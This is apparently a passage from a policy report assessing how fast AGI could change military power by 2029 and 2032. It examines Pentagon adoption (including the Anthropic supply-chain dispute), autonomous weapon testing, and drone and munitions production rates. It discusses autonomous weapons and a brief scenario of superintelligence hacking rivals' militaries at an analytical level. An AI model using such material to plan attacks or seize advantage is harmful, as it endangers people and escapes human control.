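Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models, the most capable of their time, on classified US networks. It wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed in late February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phaseout, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in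 government systems*. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the formal designation followed in early March and took effect immediately.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon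 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Without waiting for the judges, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by 10 September, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), and about seven months after the president's order.

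Seven months is quick for the Pentagon, which is evidence against the gradualist view that even software takes years to adopt. But the switch was possible because other companies had comparable models. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. In January 2028 a single company might have AGI. If it refused the government's terms, the Pentagon would have to make do with a weaker system, accept the company's restrictions or force it to comply.

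The government has prepared for that kind of conflict. In June 2026 a presidential memo required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The memo would help the Pentagon keep an AGI it was already using, but it would be less useful for getting one from a company that had never supplied the military. Compelling a company also has limits while its engineers can resign. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both lost staff after signing Pentagon contracts without the restrictions Anthropic had demanded, and OpenAI later added limits on surveillance after protests inside and outside the company.

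Most other governments would be in a weaker position, because they would depend on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. An ally that had built its war plans around an American AGI could lose access to it just as suddenly.

The main lesson for the adoption argument is that a military might not use an AI system even if it is useful. The Pentagon would not accept the supplier's terms, so it gave up a model that had raised Maven's targeting rate fivefold. A similar dispute over AGI could take up much of the first 24 months, or it could end in a day if the company agreed to the government's demands.

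### The argument at 24 and 60 months

At the end of 2029, the adoption argument would still be a good reason to expect no broad change across the US armed forces, unless there had been a major war or comparable scare. A service that chose a new AGI program on the day AGI arrived would normally still be waiting for the money. A new president will take office in January 2029, halfway through the window, and may replace the officials who set the first rules. Commanders would probably be using AGI for analysis, planning and paperwork by the end of 2029, though, since the Pentagon can put new models into existing systems within months.

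The argument is much weaker for uses of AGI that need only a few people's approval. A cyber command or a weapons laboratory could start using AGI under existing contracts once a few leaders agreed. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare. If a few such uses were enough to shift the balance between great powers, slow adoption elsewhere in the force would not prevent that shift by the end of 2029.

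By the end of 2032, slow adoption alone would be a weak reason to expect an unchanged military balance. Five years is enough time for the normal budget process to deliver money, for leaders to see what AGI has done in civilian life, and for a frightened government to change its rules. Some American delays have lasted longer, including those in the Shadow program and the Global Hawk dispute, but they were quarrels over single aircraft at a time when no rival was gaining a large advantage. A delay of more than five years would be easier to believe if AGI's benefits remained hard to see without a war.

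A government might also permanently require people to approve every strike or to control all nuclear weapons. Because this would be a choice rather than a delay, it could last well past 2032. It would protect the existing balance only if the rival made a similar choice or gained little by refusing.

Nearly all the evidence of slow adoption by a great power comes from the United States. The Cipher Brief says China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first. It gives no figures for how long Chinese units would then take to use what the companies supply. Without such figures, the American record doesn't show that both sides would be slow.

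## Testing the integration argument

An army can buy a system, authorize its use and still fight much as it did before. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared this to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. He was interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026).

Integrating an autonomous weapon takes several steps. Engineers need data from the kind of place where the weapon will fight, a computer that fits on it, and a way to keep it working when the enemy jams its radio. Testers have to try it under realistic conditions. Officers have to write doctrine (the agreed methods for fighting with it) and train people to follow it. A commander then has to trust the weapon enough to switch it on. Trouble at any one step can leave the weapon unused, so speeding up most of the steps may not help much.

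### Data, on-board computers and radio links

Military data are scarce and often in poor condition. Waymo's latest dataset for its self-driving cars covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate, and nobody has anything similar for a battlefield. According to Steckler, the US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, and the manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data were scattered and unlabeled. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter cites research suggesting that there are not yet enough data for a trustworthy autonomous air-defense network larger than Israel's Iron Dome.

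Small weapons also have little room for computers. Steckler writes that the best object detectors for small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and links to an earlier version of a survey by Sapkota and Karkee (2025), *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*. The survey covers a popular family of detectors, which are scored out of 100 on how accurately they find and label objects in everyday photographs. In the survey's current version, the smallest detector of the newest generation scores 42.3 and the largest 60.4, a gap of 30 percent. But that version appeared a month after Steckler's paper. The smallest and largest detectors of the previous generation scored 39.8 and about 53, a gap of 25 percent.

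The figure is about the right size, but it compares small models with large ones and doesn't directly measure how drones perform in the field. Small devices also don't always have to run the smallest model. Sapkota and Karkee say a modern smartphone can run the next size up at 30 frames per second, and the previous generation's model of that size scored 47.2, only 11 percent below the largest. But detectors can do much worse in weather, light or surroundings that were missing from their training data. Smoke and decoys could easily matter more than the size of the model.

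Very cheap chips are much more limited. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) collects results for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in simple electronics. At their fastest settings, they scored only 7 to 17, even on a more lenient test, and took between a tenth and two thirds of a second per image, during which a fast drone can travel many meters.

On-board computing matters so much because jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and would also cut it off from any AGI running in a data center. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a fiber-optic cable. Others carry a module that keeps steering toward a target the pilot has already chosen, which one Ukrainian company supplies for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 report from the think tank CSIS that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from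 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

Small computers are already good enough to handle the last part of an attack. They are much worse at telling a working tank from a wrecked one, or a soldier from a civilian, and a drone that fights without a pilot has to do both.

### Two weapons that took years to get right

US law requires the armed forces to test weapons in the field under realistic combat conditions. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that flies from warships, shows how long this can take. The Navy received an urgent request for it in 2011 and awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019.

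The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that year that the Fire Scout was still neither effective nor suitable for its missions. Its data link and camera performed poorly, the aircraft was unreliable, and its operators had too much to do. According to DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout*, a later version was also neither effective nor suitable, and the Navy stopped testing it in March 2024 because it was getting rid of the aircraft.

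The live trials took up little of those seven years. The main ones ran from April 2018 to March 2019 and included 35 flights and 192 hours (eight days) of operation. Most of the remaining time presumably went to building the aircraft and finding and fixing faults.

THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, took 16 years to field. The Army began developing it in 1992, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026) records that its first six intercept tests, from 1995 to 1999, all failed. Haste was partly to blame for the failures. Studies quoted by Defense Industry Daily found that a compressed flight schedule left too little time for ground tests before each flight and analysis afterward. The Army also wanted a prototype it could deploy early, so the interceptors carried too few instruments to collect the best test data.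 After a redesign, the Army activated the first battery in May 2008.

These are two of the slower programs, and militaries can field cheap weapons much faster. The LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, flew in combat less than a year after its manufacturer won a contract in summer 2025. But skipping tests can mean that failures appear in combat instead. Steckler blames limited early testing for the Switchblade's poor performance against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

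### Doctrine, training and a captain's doubts

The F-16 is a useful case because it has worked for about fifty years, and Ukraine was fighting for survival when it asked for the jets. The United States agreed in May 2023, and President Biden approved the transfer that August, according to ABC News' *F-16s have arrived to help Ukraine fight Russia*. Steckler dates the first arrivals to August 2024, though Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine reportedly receives 10 F-16 fighter jets in the first batch* (2024) gives the date as 31 July. Ukraine then needed several months, and suffered crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly the jets consistently.

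Not all of that time was needed for training. Ben Hodges, a former commander of American forces in Europe, blamed a "pitiful" number of training places for Ukrainian pilots, which he called a policy decision. Language difficulties added to the delay. A great power training its own pilots on its own aircraft would have neither problem, so the case is better evidence that mature technology can arrive slowly than of how long it takes.

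New equipment can also arrive before anyone has decided how to fight with it, as the Replicator program did when it came with no new doctrine. How useful a weapon seems can even depend on which unit owns it. According to a former operator, infantry brigades valued the Shadow drone for reconnaissance, but when the Army moved it to helicopter units, those units saw it as a liability.

The last step is a commander's trust. An AI-based software update was ready to install on one US warship during the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, but the captain put it off because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The captain may have been right, since learning new software while under missile attack is risky. Steckler's account comes from an interview with a single Navy officer, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are.

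### The same steps with AGI in 2028

AGI would help with data by labeling old recordings and finding uses for them. It would also need fewer examples than today's detectors. But it couldn't recover data the Navy never saved, or study an enemy jammer that nobody had yet switched on near an American sensor. Chinese soldiers are reportedly training to corrupt an opponent's data, so even good recordings could be misleading.

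In the test case, the AGI runs in a data center, while a small drone carries a much smaller model that the AGI may have designed. Assuming AGI therefore doesn't tell us how good the small model is. It would probably be much better than today's, because compressing models is software research, which AGI could speed up. Between 2020 and 2026, the score of the smallest detector in Sapkota and Karkee's survey rose from 34.3 to 42.3, nearly matching the 2020 score of the next size up. AGI might make several such gains within a year. It is unclear whether a chip on a cheap drone could ever run a model with a skilled soldier's judgment.

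Large aircraft and ships have room for better computers. Steckler thinks the computing and sensors needed for an unmanned fighter like Anduril's YFQ-44A are probably within reach already. Small drones are quicker to upgrade because armies use them up quickly and a better chip can go into the next batch, while a warship may have to wait for its next period in dock.

AGI would speed up live testing less. As an invented example, suppose that each round of tests takes six months: two to analyze the last flights and redesign the weapon, three to make new parts, and one to fly again. If AGI cut the analysis and redesign to a few days, a round would take just over four months, and a program could fit nearly six rounds into 24 months instead of four. If the faults were all in software, the program would need no new parts, so a round would take little more than a month and about 20 would fit. Both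 the Fire Scout and THAAD had serious hardware faults, so they would have gained much less than a weapon whose main problem was its code.

Simulation could replace some test flights, but only if it includes the conditions that cause trouble. The Navy's November 2015 trial of the Fire Scout took place on land, and DOT&E called the results "overly optimistic" because the Navy had not completed testing aboard ship. A simulation built from those flights would probably have been too optimistic as well. AGI might guess that salt spray, a moving deck or a ship's own radar would cause problems, but someone would still have to test for them at sea.

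AGI should make the desk work around testing much quicker. In 2025 an Army team built a tool that drafts evaluation plans. *Solving The Wrong Problem* (Bader, 2026) says the tool worked well but left the underlying workflow unchanged. AGI could propose a better workflow. It could also make up for some of the staff DOT&E has lost. Steckler says a May 2025 memo cut the office's staff by nearly 74 percent, while War on the Rocks puts the cut at roughly half and adds that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. AGI could read the data from all of those programs, but it could not make anyone act on a bad result.

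AGI could draft a doctrine manual in a day and test it in thousands of simulated battles, but units would still need exercises to find out whether they could follow it. The Pentagon may have a suitable organization for this by then. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, three months before AGI arrives in the test case. That date is a target, and Congress still has to authorize the command.

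Training would matter less if machines replaced the people who need it. Operators of the Army's larger drones now train for at least a year, and soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot of small attack drones needs about three months to become minimally effective. Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but they require better sensors and computers, and commanders who will let them attack without a pilot. Some of the time saved on training would therefore go to hardware and testing. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperformed the available autonomous systems.

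Faster research could even make integration harder. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up undersea sensing research tenfold, and warn that no military has the structures or culture to cope with a century of military science every decade. A navy might still be training crews on one sensor when a better one was ready. It would have to decide which generations of sensors to skip, and if it tried to adopt them all, rivals that chose well could gain on it.

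### Very capable and still not trusted

An agent can be capable without being reliable. One that succeeds in 90 percent of independent attempts will almost always succeed at least once in five tries, but will succeed in all five only 59 percent of the time. That may be good enough for a programmer who can discard the failures, but it would not be for an air-defense crew. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, and that larger models were often less consistent when they repeated a task.

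AGI as defined here is about as dependable as a good professional, so that result for early-2026 agents may not apply to it. But officers would still have to check its dependability themselves, and a good record in an office is limited evidence of how a system behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The small model on the drone isn't AGI, so it would need its own evidence.

Copies of the same software also fail together. If 1,000 pilots each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new decoy, about 10 will probably misread it. If 1,000 drones run identical software, there may be a 1 percent chance that all of them misread it. A commander could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, even though the average number of mistakes is the same.

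One way to build trust is to give AI narrow jobs. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programs, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. This suits today's systems but would waste much of what AGI could do, because people will struggle to check a plan that no human staff would have thought of.

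Distrust would delay AGI's use only while governments thought it was safe to wait. Panter warns that extreme skepticism could give less scrupulous competitors an advantage, and a government that believed its rival had already given AGI control of weapons might follow without finishing its tests. The United States similarly rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete in the Second World War, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Competition can therefore lead governments to put AGI in weapons despite their distrust, but the state that hurries may end up with the weaker force.

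### Software that runs in data centers

Command, intelligence and planning software avoids most of these steps. It doesn't have to fit on a weapon, its developers can fix a fault without making new parts, and testers can run the same case thousands of times. In Maven's case, a new model quickly sped up a system that headquarters staff already knew well.

Some integration work remains. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. If a headquarters near the front lost its connection to a distant data center, it would need its own computers. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington also warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate its output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics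 warn*).

At the end of 2029, the integration argument would be a weak reason to expect major headquarters to still plan and analyze as they did in 2027. It would be a stronger reason to expect little change in smaller units with poor connections and old equipment. By the end of 2032 it would be weak for both, since five years is enough to install local computers and retrain staff.

Doubt about whether AGI planning makes a military fight better would last longer, because without a war, a military might use it everywhere and still not know. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but gives little reason to expect the effect to come late.

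### Autonomous weapons

The gradualists' argument is much stronger for weapons. To get from contract to clearance within 24 months, a program like the Fire Scout would have to take 71 percent less time than it did, and one like THAAD 88 percent less. AGI would be unlikely to save that much time in a program that needed new hardware and repeated live tests. Integration therefore remains a strong reason to doubt that autonomous weapons designed after AGI arrives would change how a whole force fights by the end of 2029.

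The main exception is new software for weapons that units already have. A better guidance model for small drones could spread within months, especially in an army at war. An army that had bought many drones with spare computing power before AGI arrived could gain a lot from a single update. Its commanders would still have to install it, though, and the warship captain's hesitation suggests that they might be reluctant. Aircraft already in development in 2028 could be another exception, because they might need only their last rounds of testing.

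How well the argument holds through the end of 2032 depends heavily on the type of weapon. The Fire Scout's schedule would need to shrink by only 29 percent to fit into 60 months, which seems plausible with AGI doing the design and analysis. Cheap drones could go through many generations in that time, so slow integration would be a poor reason to expect little change in them. THAAD's schedule would need to shrink by 69 percent, and a program that complex could easily still be unfinished. Most of the large warships and missile defenses in service at the end of 2032 would probably be ones that existed, or were well into development, when AGI arrived.

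## Testing the production argument

The production argument is that factories still have to build a weapon even after it has passed its tests and its crew has been trained. This argument allows for a more capable AGI than the arguments about adoption and integration do, because it could be right even if AI did all of the thinking. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, set it out in a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point on how the armed forces should prepare for AGI.

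Lavelle describes weapons development as a series of steps. Fighting reveals a problem, researchers establish the science behind a possible solution, engineers build a prototype, testers find out whether it works, and factories mass-produce it. At present, skilled human thinking is the scarcest input at every step. AGI would make it abundant, and the pace would then depend on what remained scarce, which Lavelle takes to be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that bring data back from combat. An AGI could finish the plans for a new missile very quickly, but someone would still have to rebuild the assembly line, find the raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople.

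Lavelle's production argument assumes AGI from the start, so it doesn't depend on AGI arriving late. Lavelle thinks the pace of military innovation could shift from decades to weeks, and that the advantage will go to countries whose factories are ready, so this isn't quite an argument for slow change. Whether production would delay a change in the military balance therefore depends on how long factories take to get ready and how fast their output can grow after that.

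One of Lavelle's reasons, that general-purpose robots are still clumsy, may not hold for long. Lavelle cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI does well at games and code but struggles to move around the real world. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the real-time control and spatial reasoning to run a robot. The hardware has been good enough for decades. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, but each one needed a human operator. If Binder is right, AGI would soon fix the clumsiness, and the remaining problem would be that few robots exist.

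### What a drone war uses up

Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. At that rate, an army would use up 100,000 drones in about 11 days. Ukraine also fires thousands of air-defense missiles and millions of artillery shells a year.

American deliveries are much smaller. According to a Pentagon announcement of 4 November, carried in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), US forces in the Middle East had received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones that year. Ukraine uses that many drones of all kinds in about three and a half hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because most Ukrainian drones are small and cheap and the American figure covers one regional command that was not fighting a war on Ukraine's scale, but the gap is still very large.

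Part of the gap comes from wages. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. Parts matter more. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market and over 80 percent of the world market, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. US rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer said this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Even so, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

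AGI could redesign a motor to use different materials or find an overlooked supplier, but it could not replace a battery industry through design alone. In a war with China, American output might fall before it rose, because mass production would need alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't exist yet.

An AI boom could also divert parts from weapons production. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that the company competes for engines with the builders of AI data centers, who buy the same Caterpillar models for their generators. Binder expects AGI to set off a much larger rush, in which investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers and the prices of physical goods rise at first. A defense ministry with a fixed budget might then get fewer weapons for its money in 2028 than in 2027.

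LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, is a useful case because its makers started with a working design, which is roughly what AGI might provide for many weapons. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees, and its contract was worth only $30 million. The company showed the drone at the Pentagon in July 2025, and it was in combat about eight months later (The New Arab, *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*, 2026). *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reported the confirmation on 28 February.

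Making LUCAS in large numbers has taken longer. The government owns the design, so several companies could build the drone, but SpektreWorks held the manufacturing contracts in March, according to The New Arab. The same month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning mass production. In November, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) described a $9 million contract for the robotics company Machina to prove that its robots can build LUCAS at remote sites. The count of about 1,300 attack drones delivered to the Middle East covers LUCAS and any other models.

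Price doesn't seem to explain the small number of LUCAS drones. At about $35,000 each, 1,300 of them would cost around $46 million, and the Pentagon spent about $782 million on unmanned and counter-drone systems for the region that year. The cause could be limited factory capacity or modest orders. In either case, a good design got a few drones into combat within months but didn't lead to production in the quantities Ukraine uses.

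### How fast factories have grown before

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a physical product. American fighter aircraft production in the Second World War is a fast case. Annual output had been growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, and the war raised that factor to 2.8, so output doubled about every eight months.

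Artillery shell production has grown more slowly. Combined American and European output was roughly flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, doubling about every 16 months.

Politics probably explains much of the difference. In the Second World War, governments redirected whole economies and converted car factories to make military vehicles. The United States and the European Union expanded shell production while they were at peace, so most of their industry carried on as before. Shell production is probably the better guide to a tense rivalry after AGI arrives, while fighter production is a better guide to a total war.

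Growth at these rates can start only when a factory is ready. Denain and Rivière find that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, sometimes only 6 to 9, and two years or more in most Western countries. Starting an industry from almost nothing is harder still. American synthetic rubber production grew by a factor of 4.65 a year during the war, faster than fighter production, but the industry took four years to build.

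Nobody in these cases had AGI. With it, managers could find the best plants to convert, rewrite the software for every machine tool, and give each new worker an expert instructor. That might beat the historical rates, but some of the time goes to installing and adjusting precision equipment, which would still have to be done by hand.

### Robot factories and the industrial explosion

The argument for fast change, in reply to Lavelle, is that AGI would lead to machines that can build factories. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, so that robot factories multiply and the leading state can produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economies could grow by tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' "within at most a decade". He also admits that nobody knows the limits of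 science or how much frictions could slow things down.

An economy growing by 30 percent a year would be 3.7 times as large after the five years of the test case. That would be extraordinary, but it would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Weapons output can grow faster than the economy because a government can move resources into it. A hypothetical state that uses 2 percent of its industry for weapons could make ten times as many by using 20 percent, even if its industry did not grow. This kind of expansion depends more on political will than on robots, and it has to stop when the government runs out of industry to convert.

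In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how AI and robots could cause an industrial explosion. They explain that extra machines have limited value today because people have to run them, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build more factories and power plants. They estimate that output could then double every few years or even every few months. They note that some living things copy themselves within days or weeks, but they don't claim to know how fast industry could eventually grow. They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

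*The industrial explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories copy themselves about once a year. The last stage relies on nanotechnology, very small machines that build things to order.

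The stage in which AI directs human workers matters most to the test case, because it doesn't require capable robots. If "a few years" means three, a tenfold rise in output would mean doubling about every 11 months, between the rates for fighters and shells. But fighter production could grow by taking workers and factories from other industries. Total physical output can't grow that way, so the rise would have to come from much better use of the same people and machines. The wartime cases give little support for a gain that large.

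Binder made a more detailed estimate of how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced workers and most output went into building more machines. The estimate uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder found that output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The estimate assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so Binder thinks actual growth would probably be faster.

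That rate is for an economy that has already automated its work. In Binder's model of the transition, growth starts slowly because the economy begins with few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the test case, electricity generation would first have doubled around the start of 2032, a year before the 60-month judgment.

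Binder accepts that companies would need time to put AGI to use, but calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But the test case assumes AGI arrives before 2030, so a delay of a few years could take up most of the window.

Preparing for war would also slow the industrial expansion, because weapons don't add to the economy's capacity to produce more. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months instead of about every 12. A government that expected to fight in 2029 would have to divert steel and machine tools from the expansion that was supposed to make it dominant by 2032.

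Denain and Rivière partially check the robot estimates by asking what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027, almost exactly when AGI arrives in the test case. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if enough parts were available. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

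The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers took the world's entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. Much of 2028 would go into building production capacity instead of robots.

These estimates assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, so they don't refute the faster forecasts. But robots that build robots would have little effect until many capable ones existed, so the estimates are a better guide to 2029 than to 2032. Even 3 million new humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

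### The arithmetic of the test case

Suppose the state with AGI spends the first six months of 2028 retooling, and its weapons output then grows at a steady rate. By the end of 2029, after 18 months of growth, output would be about 2.8 times its starting level if it doubled every year and 8 times if it doubled every six months. By the end of 2032, after 54 months of growth, it would be about 23 times and 512 times its starting level, respectively.

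| Growth after retooling | Output at the end of 2029 | Output at the end of 2032 | Months from AGI to tenfold output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year, like recent shell production | 2.2 times | 11 times | 58 |
| Doubling every year | 2.8 times | 23 times | 46 |
| 2.8 times a year, like wartime fighters | 4.7 times | 103 times | 33 |
| Doubling every six months | 8 times | 512 times | 26 |

The last column also gives the time needed to match a rival whose output starts ten times higher and does not grow. At all four rates, the state with AGI catches up after the end of 2029 but before the end of 2032. At the rate for shells, it catches up only two months before the end of 2032.

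A workshop that makes 1,000 drones a year might be able to grow 512-fold, but a national industry would probably run short of parts first, so the largest figures in the table are not forecasts. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, up from 16 million in 2025. That would be about a 6- to 12-fold increase, even with a huge rise in demand.

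Retooling time has a large effect on the results. If the state had to build new factories and they took 24 months, its output would not have grown at all by the end of 2029. Reaching ten times the original output would take 44 months if output doubled every six months. If it doubled every year, it would take 64 months, which is after the end of 2032. A country with many car plants to convert could therefore raise output much sooner than one that had to build new factories.

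The size of the starting gap matters just as much. A state that began level with its rival would have 2.8 times the rival's output by the end of 2029 if its output doubled yearly, or 8 times if it doubled every six months. Either would be a serious advantage in a long war. If a state began with a tenth of its rival's output and immediately lost half of that because it could no longer get foreign parts, the gap would be twentyfold. Closing it would take 58 months instead of 46 with yearly doubling, or 32 instead of 26 with six-month doubling.

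The table measures how fast a state makes weapons, not how many it owns. The production rate is what counts for drones that an army uses up within weeks, but the total matters more for missiles and aircraft that last for years. Suppose the state with AGI starts at 1,000 missiles a year and its rival makes 10,000. If the first state's output doubled yearly, their rates would be equal after 46 months, but by then the rival would have made about 38,000 missiles since AGI arrived and the state with AGI only about 13,500. The state with AGI would not catch up in total missiles until about month 70, well after the end of 2032. If its output doubled every six months, it would catch up at about month 39.

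### When the rival grows too

A great power is unlikely to keep its arms production flat while a rival's grows rapidly. It wouldn't need AGI to respond, because the United States and Europe expanded shell production without it. Suppose the larger producer also starts expanding in mid-2028, at the rate shell production grew. A rival that doubled its output every year would then need more than 14 years to close a tenfold gap, rather than the 46 months it would need if the larger producer didn't expand. A rival that doubled its output every six months would need about 38 months, rather than 26.

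A modest response from the rival makes an enormous difference if AGI speeds up production moderately, but much less if AGI speeds it up a lot. If both states grew at the same rate from the same date, the gap would never close.

A head start can also change the balance, even if the rival later grows just as fast. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Closing a tenfold gap this way would take a head start of about 40 months with yearly doubling, or 20 months with doubling every six months. How long a state could keep such a lead depends partly on how soon its rival also gets AGI.

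The state that gets AGI first may not be the one that builds fastest. If a new factory takes under a year to build in China and more than two in the United States, China could get AGI a year after the United States and still open its new factories first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant. If it could, slow American production would shift the military balance in that state's favor rather than keep it stable.

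The production argument is therefore strong for the end of 2029 if the state with AGI starts far behind in output or has to build new factories. It is weaker if the two sides start with equal output and the state with AGI can convert existing plants. By the end of 2032, it would be risky to rely on slow production to limit the supply of cheap drones, since even at the growth rate for shells, output would have risen elevenfold. The argument would hold better for long-lasting weapons, for products that depend on a few scarce parts, and against a rival that was also expanding production quickly.

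### Better software for weapons already in stock

The main exception is software, because it can improve weapons an army already owns. In Ukraine, for example, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 15 to 75 percent, so the same number of drones could reach about five times as many targets. Getting the same result by increasing production fivefold would take about 28 months if output doubled every year, or 14 months if it doubled every six months.

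That calculation somewhat exaggerates the military gain. According to Steckler, the strikes are still imprecise, and a drone that reaches a vehicle may not destroy it. Once 75 percent of drones reach their targets, perfect navigation could increase the number that do by only a third, so AGI will have less to improve if armies have already installed good guidance by 2028. Many older drones would also need new modules to run the software, and those modules would have to be manufactured.

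AGI might produce larger gains in other weapons. Suppose a navy fires two interceptors at each incoming missile because it can't be sure that one will hit. If better radar software made one interceptor enough, each ship could stop twice as many missiles with the interceptors already on board. The navy wouldn't have to wait for factories to build more interceptors, but it would still have to test the software and persuade captains to rely on it.

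This is why Lavelle wants the armed forces to build large numbers of drones before the software for them is good, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. An army that followed this advice could change quickly in 2028, while one that waited for AGI before ordering drones would have to wait for factories to build them. Since armies often keep their stocks secret, a rival might not know which kind of army it was facing.

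Cyberattacks are a more complete exception because they don't require weapons factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might provide a decisive advantage even before anyone deploys them widely, partly because they could hack an opponent's military. The production argument does not rule this out.

### Why an early date helps the argument only at first

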